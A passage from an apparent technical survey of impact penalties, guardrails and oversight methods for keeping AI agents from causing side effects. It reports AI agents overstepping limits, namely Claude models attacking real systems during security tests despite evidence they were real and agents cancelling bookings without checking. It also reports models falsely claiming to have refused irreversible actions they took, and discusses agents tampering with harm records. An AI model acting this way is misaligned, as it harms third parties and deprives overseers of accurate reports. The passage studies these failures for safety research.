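One might hope that these errors will disappear as agents become more capable. The theorem by Richens and colleagues, that a competent general agent must contain a world model, is the best theoretical reason to think so, but it has strict conditions. The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, and its rules can't change. The agent must see the full state, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. For every goal made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. If a transition has true probability $p$, an observer can then use the agent's choices to obtain an estimate $\hat p$ with

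$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a sticky door opens with some unknown probability when a robot pushes it. An observer tells the robot to push the door 50 times and lets it choose between two goals, having the door open more than $k$ times or at most $k$ times. A competent robot chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. The observer varies $k$ to find where the robot's choice switches, and $k/50$ at that point is roughly the probability that the door opens. The robot must be able to repeat the push many times, so the proof excludes irreversible changes.

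The strict conditions may not all be necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered fairly accurate models from them even though every agent failed completely at some goals. But the agent does need goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that optimizes only for the next outcome give no information about the transition probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly.

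Competence at a set of goals guarantees knowledge only of what those goals depend on. Suppose all of a robot's goals concern where a box ends up, and two possible worlds differ only in whether a vase breaks when the robot hits it. The same behaviour is best in both worlds, so the robot can do its job perfectly without knowing which one it is in. It would need to know if it also had to break the vase or keep it whole on request. The theorem therefore covers effects that an agent can reliably bring about or prevent when asked, but it may not cover side effects, because these are often things nobody thought to ask about.

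Its error bound is also loose for rare events, which include many accidents. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove the model exists, not that the agent uses it when it plans. Similarly, Zhang's agents could work out what a record would lock but usually did so only after a reminder.

### A wrong belief about the setting

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had explained the first three incidents by saying that the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September because the models had discounted considerable evidence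 that the systems were real.

The clearest case was Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident separately to other copies of the model, and the copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its steps. In 72 percent, it treated what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the rest it didn't consider the question. Unlike the models in the database tests, which lacked information, this model had the information and could interpret it correctly in another context.

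Anthropic interrupted a copy of the incident and asked Mythos 5 for the probability that the target was real, and it answered 5 percent. When asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it lowered its answer to 1 or 2 percent. A penalty that multiplied the real damage by this probability would have counted 5 percent of the damage after the first answer and at most 2 percent after the second. Adding more auxiliary rewards wouldn't help, because a mistake about the whole setting shrinks every predicted effect at once, while mistakes about separate effects may partly cancel.

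The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described its answer as a private note (27 percent of cases) than when it didn't (13 percent). Agents can also misreport their past actions. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of 17 leading models, found that some took irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused. So a designer who asks an agent to report its own impact can't assume that the answer is the agent's best estimate.

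This may have been an honest mistake or a distortion that served the agent. Mythos 5 had no impact penalty to lower, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being misleading. But honest errors usually shrink as evidence accumulates, and this one grew. Soon after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88 percent of its answers to follow-up questions. Much later, with far more evidence available, it acknowledged them in almost none. The evidence of intent is weak, but an agent that underestimates its effects will compute too small a penalty whether or not it means to.

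Weak belief updating may also occur outside security tests. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 517 people and five leading models in small grid worlds. After exploring, they had to predict hidden parts of a scene, notice when the rules had changed, and plan. People did much better than the models, which are now more than a year old, and Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how people revised their beliefs.

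### Failing to predict, or predicting and acting anyway

In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. It almost never questioned that assumption. Since the model was already right that the target was real, greater accuracy on that point could not have helped. It needed a reason to hold back or to check that it had permission. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the action, the model went ahead much less often.

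If the robot breaks the vase because its model underestimates the chance of breakage, correcting the model is enough to make it go around. But with λ = 1, even a robot with a perfect model scores the straight route at 9.45 and the detour at 8.95, so it goes straight and breaks the vase.

Everyday office tasks can produce both failures. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to take an irreversible action, such as cancelling a person's flight reservation, when two reservations matched the description. In one version, the search tool displayed one reservation but reported that there were two. A group of 36 earlier agents went ahead in 54 percent of runs. When asked separately, most could state the number of matches, but the majority of these agents disregarded that information and acted anyway in at least a quarter of their runs.

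The newest models that Zhao and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, had largely stopped ignoring evidence in this simple task. When the tool gave a sign of a second reservation, they always opened it and never cancelled either one. But when the tool displayed one reservation and gave no sign of another, they acted in 93 to 100 percent of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that choosing more carefully when to act can't fix this. If none of the permitted searches can distinguish one matching record from two, an agent will act equally often in both situations unless it first asks the user.

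An impact penalty is meant to stop an agent from taking actions that it predicts will be harmful, by lowering the score of those actions. It might have restrained Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was real, if the penalty's weight, λ, was high enough. It would have done much less for Mythos 5 unless someone first corrected its belief about the target, and correcting the belief without a penalty might not have been enough either. When Anthropic added evidence at one decision point that the target was real, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility rose from 11 to 88 percent, but it still took the action in about 45 percent of runs, as before. It abandoned that route only when told unambiguously that the system was on the public internet.

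Testing newer models for these two failures is difficult. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test can't show whether they would recognize a real system, or whether they would stop if they did.

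## Remedies: caution, outside evidence and calibration

An agent can compare several models before it acts, since it can't yet compare its own model with the truth. An ensemble is a group of models that designers train separately, for example from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. The models usually agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. A cautious agent can compute the penalty with each model and use the highest result.

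### The highest of several penalties

Suppose the robot has three models that differ only in how likely the vase is to break on the straight route. With λ = 5, they give that route these AUP penalties and scores:

| Chance that the vase breaks | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.050 | 9.75 |
| 10 percent | 0.099 | 9.50 |
| 100 percent | 0.547 | 7.27 |
| Average of the three penalties | 0.232 | 8.84 |

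Every model gives the detour a score of 8.75. If the robot averages the penalties, it goes straight and breaks the vase, because two of its models are badly wrong. If it uses the highest penalty, it takes the detour, even though only one of its three models is accurate.

Using the highest penalty also makes it harder for the agent to benefit from underestimates. With three models whose errors are independent, all three have to underestimate the same plan's penalty. For an agent choosing among 100 plans, the average underestimate for the chosen plan falls from 2.5 standard deviations to about 0.9.

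The disadvantage is that noise increases the penalty for harmless actions even more. In the earlier example of noisy Q-values, the expected penalty for an action that changes nothing rises from 1.13 with one model to 1.88 with the highest of three and 2.66 with the highest of ten. The agent therefore freezes at a lower λ.

An ensemble of three models doesn't help if all three omit the vase, because the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is then zero for both routes in every model. If one model includes the vase, the highest penalty for the straight route is 0.5, and the robot goes around. Averaging the three penalties would give 0.17, and the robot would go straight. An ensemble can therefore catch a missing effect if its members differ in what they represent, but copies of one architecture trained on the same recordings probably leave out the same things.

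### A pessimistic agent

The robot also has to decide which models are plausible enough to count. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that assigns a probability to every model in a very large set and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. At each step it takes the most probable models, in order, until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total probability. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

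$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models the agent kept and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected reward of policy π if model ν is right. The agent has no separate impact penalty, but if the models differ only in a penalty, the model with the highest penalty gives the lowest expected reward. Suppose the robot gives its three models probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the accurate model is the one at 10 percent. At β = 0.8 the robot keeps only the first two and breaks the vase. At β = 0.95 it keeps all three and goes around.

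Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it asks a mentor to choose an action when the mentor's policy looks sufficiently better than the agent's own worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking falls towards zero, but they don't bound how long this takes.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Take the vase breaking. The set of models includes a twin of the true world, identical until the vase breaks and without any reward afterwards. While the vase is whole, the twin predicts exactly what the true model predicts, so no observation can count against it. If β is high enough to keep the twin in $\mathcal{M}^\beta$, breaking the vase has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent does something else or asks the mentor. With $w$ for the true model's initial probability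 and $c$ for the twin's initial probability as a fraction of $w$, the chance that the agent never breaks the vase unprecedented and unasked is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

If $c$ and $w$ are both 0.01, a 99 percent guarantee requires β = 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that $w$ could rise a great deal if the mentor chooses the actions for a long period before the agent takes over.

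This is the strongest theoretical answer to effects designers didn't foresee, because nobody has to describe the event. But it needs a set of models that contains the true world and a twin for every event of concern. Searching such a set is practical only when the models are very simple. An ensemble of five neural networks wouldn't contain the twin for the vase. The agent also can't tell good novelties from bad ones, so it may leave a drawer shut until the mentor opens it. Once a vase has broken, the theorem doesn't protect the next one. Cohen and Hutter also cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

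### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the same kind of caution to a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an action if its probability of harm may be too high. They imagine a committee whose members all have theories that fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority, but the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is always at least as high as the correct one.

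To stop absurd theories from deciding everything, the guardrail ranks theories by their probability given the data. It keeps a theory only if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. With $K_\alpha$ for the theories it keeps, the bound is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \in K_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

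This holds at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided α is smaller than δ times the initial probability of the true theory. If that initial probability is zero, there is no guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten bits determines which features pay. The machine explodes if a single payout is too large, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first, so a 95 percent guarantee needs α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to one, it blocked very little and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages the probability of harm over all the lists,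 sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even in this simple world, the agent lost most of its usefulness under the guarantee, and Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

Their analysis also covers one kind of distortion. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records harm. Both fit the data equally well until the recording first fails. After that, the data favour the second theory, which is wrong, because the data consist of the records. A small enough α keeps both theories under consideration until then. If the true theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper. It would need to block that attempt, because successful tampering would weaken the evidence for the true theory.

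This kind of guardrail needs data about what is harmful, whereas an impact penalty is appealing because designers don't have to define harm. They could apply the same search for a cautious theory to a penalty, using the highest estimated impact instead of the highest probability of harm.

### Learning side effects from people

When no model includes an effect, information about it has to come from outside the models. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* notes that an inaccurate model may fail to predict side effects. People can often see these effects and can tell the agent about them.

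*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) considers an agent that pushes a box across a room. The agent's model includes everything it needs for the task but omits the dirt the box leaves on a rug. The agent collects feedback after deployment, learns to predict a penalty for each action in each state, and plans again with that penalty, without needing a baseline or auxiliary goals.

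The penalty stays separate from the task reward, so a mistake in it can't corrupt the agent's information about its task. The user sets a slack instead of a weight λ. The slack is the amount of expected task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects. To find the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, the agent plans once with every action available and once without the harmful ones, then subtracts the second plan's expected task reward from the first's. In the vase example, this gives 10 − 9 = 1. The slack is easier to interpret than λ because it is in the same units as the task reward. But the agent uses all the slack it is given, even if the last part reduces side effects only slightly.

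Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What the agent concludes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for randomly chosen actions | The severity of each effect | People can seldom give exact figures |
| Approval or disapproval of randomly chosen actions | Which actions are acceptable | An action is hard to judge in isolation |
| Corrections while the agent works | Every other action in that state is unacceptable | Someone has to watch all the time |
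| Demonstrations of the task | Its own action is harmful wherever it differs | No information about states the person didn't visit |

The tests used 15-by-15 grids, one with a box to push and one with a car that could splash pedestrians. With 500 randomly chosen queries, exact penalties and strict approval reduced side effects significantly. Corrections needed fewer examples. With lenient approval, which penalized only severe effects, the mild ones remained. Demonstrations didn't always help, even when there were more of them.

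Hundreds of labels is a lot for such small worlds, especially since the designers had already chosen the relevant features. In the box test, the predictor used only two: whether the agent was pushing the box and what kind of surface it was on. Saisubramanian and colleagues state that the agent's description of the world must be detailed enough for it to learn the side effect. Suppose the description leaves out the surface, a fifth of the squares have a rug, and dirtying a rug carries a penalty of 10. The agent can then learn at best an average penalty of 2 for pushing the box over any square, so it has no reason to steer around the rug. Feedback can therefore correct the penalty for something the model represents, but somebody still has to add any missing variable.

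The tests also covered only effects that are tolerable, always follow from the same action and appear immediately, which excludes a slow leak. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reduces the burden of feedback by choosing what to ask and which kind of feedback to request, and reports good results in four simulated domains.

People can also change the agent's surroundings instead of the agent. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a method in which a person makes small changes that reduce side effects without getting in the way of the task. In the box example, someone could check the agent's planned route and roll up the rug. This works even if the agent can't represent rugs, and it can prevent side effects that the agent couldn't avoid while doing its task. It requires someone who can foresee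 the damage and rearrange the place, so it suits a warehouse better than the open internet.

### Asking what may change

An agent needs far fewer answers if it asks about features of the world rather than about actions. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the agent leaves every feature unchanged unless it knows that changing it is fine. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and the others require the robot to open a door and perhaps move a box.

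The robot first plans as if it could change anything and notes what the plan changes. It then plans again with those features locked, and repeats this until no new features appear. In this example it needs to ask only about the carpet, one door and two boxes, because no answer would lead it to change the third box or another door. If the robot may ask about only a few features, it chooses the question that minimizes its maximum regret, meaning the most it could lose by not having asked a better one.

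That method assumes the robot already has some safe way to do its task. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drop this assumption and look for the fewest questions that either find a safe plan or prove there is none. In one example, two routes both change one shared feature, and each also changes another. The shared feature has a 50 percent chance of being free to change, and each of the others has a 60 percent chance. A robot that starts by asking about a likelier feature asks 2.24 questions on average. One that starts with the shared feature asks 1.7, because a refusal there rules out both routes.

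Answering two questions takes much less effort than providing 500 labels, but it gives the robot less information. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot knows exactly what each action does and lacks only permission. The robot won't ask about the vase if its model doesn't predict that the straight route breaks it, or wrongly estimates that the breakage is impossible. Querying therefore removes the need to choose λ or auxiliary goals, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

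### Adjusting λ after losses

A designer who can't check the penalty in advance can at least adjust it after seeing what happens. Overman and Bayati call their version of this Calibrated Collective Oversight. Each evaluator $q_i$ gives every available action a score. An evaluator can be a smaller language model, a simple rule or a Q-function. The penalty has the same form as AUP's, without the divisor:

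$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|$$

Here $a_0$ is a baseline action that the designer considers safe. The agent picks the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t \Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own score for the action. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The designer chooses the target loss rate α (unrelated to the α in the guardrail) and the step size η. With both set to 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a safe step lowers it by 0.01. Nine safe steps cancel one violation, so λ stays level when one step in ten is a violation.

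Let $\bar\lambda$ be a value of λ at which the agent always chooses the baseline. For any sequence of situations, however unfavourable, Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to step $t$ is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

If $\bar\lambda$ is 20, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.1, the second term is 2.01 after 100 steps, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1. After 10,000 steps it is 0.02. In a constructed worst case, an agent with these settings and a 10 percent target does harm at each of its first 223 steps.

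The proof assumes that every action except the baseline gets a positive penalty. The guarantee comes from making λ so large that the agent chooses the baseline, but increasing λ has no effect on an action whose penalty is zero.

How large λ has to be depends on the evaluators. Let $B$ be the most that any action can beat the baseline by in the agent's own score, and κ the smallest penalty that any harmful action gets. Every harmful action loses to the baseline once

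$$\lambda \ge \frac{B}{\kappa}$$

With $B$ = 10 and κ = 0.5, λ = 20 is enough. If the evaluators' errors can add up to 0.2, the penalty can be off by twice that, or 0.4, because each evaluator scores both the action and the baseline. The margin may then be only 0.1, which raises the required λ to 100. If κ is zero, no λ suffices, as in the case of the missing vase, but with evaluators in place of models. Random noise will usually make the penalty slightly positive and so satisfy the assumption. But the λ needed to stop the harmful action could then be enormous, and raising λ that far would stop almost every other action first.

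### How calibration performed

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged one ethical concern, such as harm or honesty. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
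|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |

At a 10 percent target, violations in the first game fell by about half. Reward fell by 9 percent, which was within the variation between runs. In the second game, the agent lost almost a quarter of its reward. Results were similar in a code-editing test, where weaker models kept a stronger agent's harmful changes close to the target rate.

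The games were an easy setting in one respect, because the method always had a baseline with zero loss and exact values for the losses it was controlling. The games have no action for doing nothing, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations according to labels that Sonnet supplied. The same labels determined the loss and the results in the table. The results show that adjusting λ works when such labels are available, but not how to get them.

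Overman and Bayati also compared their method, which adjusts λ, with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2. They used a gridworld where animals are common in summer and scarce in winter, and the agent has to reach a goal without entering squares that contain animals. When both methods harmed animals on about the same share of steps (22.5 percent for AUP and 22.9 percent for theirs), their method earned a reward of 70 and AUP earned 62. Their method's violation rate also varied much less between runs.

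Over one 70-step stretch of summer, AUP did more harm than the adjustable agent (88 against 61) and waited longer. In winter, AUP once stood still for 33 steps. The adjustable agent explored nearly twice as many squares that season but did far more harm (55 against 19). Overman and Bayati consider this the correct trade-off because winter carries less risk. Over the two stretches together, though, their agent did slightly more harm (116 against 107). The loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animal, so harming ten animals in one step counted the same as harming one. Both agents used exact auxiliary Q-values, so the experiment compares a fixed λ with a changing one and provides little evidence about learned penalties.

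### What the losses leave out

Calibration corrects a penalty that is too small or too large overall, as long as someone observes the losses. Delayed reports lengthen the early period but don't change the eventual rate. Reporting errors that average to zero also fade over time, but consistent errors don't. If an observer misses half of the violations at random, λ settles where the recorded rate is 10 percent and the real rate is 20 percent. An effect that nobody records doesn't change λ, and a permanent loss that appears years later may be recorded too late to help.

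Rare catastrophes are another gap, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. Before the first loss, every step lowers λ, so the agent is least restricted just before its first disaster. The rule as stated can also push λ below zero, which would reward the agent for departing from the baseline, though a designer can prevent this by stopping λ at zero. Keeping the long-run average loss low is useful for small, frequent and repairable harms, but it isn't much of a safeguard against a harm that can happen only once.

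The guarantee also holds only if the baseline does no harm. For tasks such as driving, where doing nothing is dangerous, Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe policy, but they note this takes time and isn't always feasible.

### A separate model for the penalty

Another advantage of the outside evaluators is that the agent doesn't plan with them, so it can't lower its estimated impact by editing its own beliefs. The same is true of the frozen network in SafeLife. Designers can also train a separate penalty model on recordings of broken vases, spills and scratched walls, even though those recordings would be useless for delivering boxes.

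A separate model makes the penalty less reliable when the agent's own model is more accurate. Suppose the robot has learned that the straight route is certain to break the vase, but the separate model's estimate is still 10 percent. The straight route still scores higher than the detour, so the robot knowingly breaks the vase. If the penalty had used the robot's own model, the robot would have taken the detour once it learned this. A designer could compute the penalty with both models and use the higher result. The robot could then never lower its penalty below the separate estimate by corrupting its own model, and anything it learned about fragile vases would still count.

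This arrangement still misses whatever both models omit. Even a locked model depends on cameras and reports that the agent may be able to influence. Without any tampering, an agent may also learn to find actions that the separate model misjudges. Bengio and colleagues call this an open problem for their guardrail.

The separate model also needs updates, because without them it will misjudge tools and situations that appeared after its training. If designers update it with the agent's own experience, the agent's choices affect what the model learns. Using other data, such as recordings of people or deliberate tests, avoids that influence, but someone has to keep collecting examples of kinds of damage that the agent may be the first to cause.
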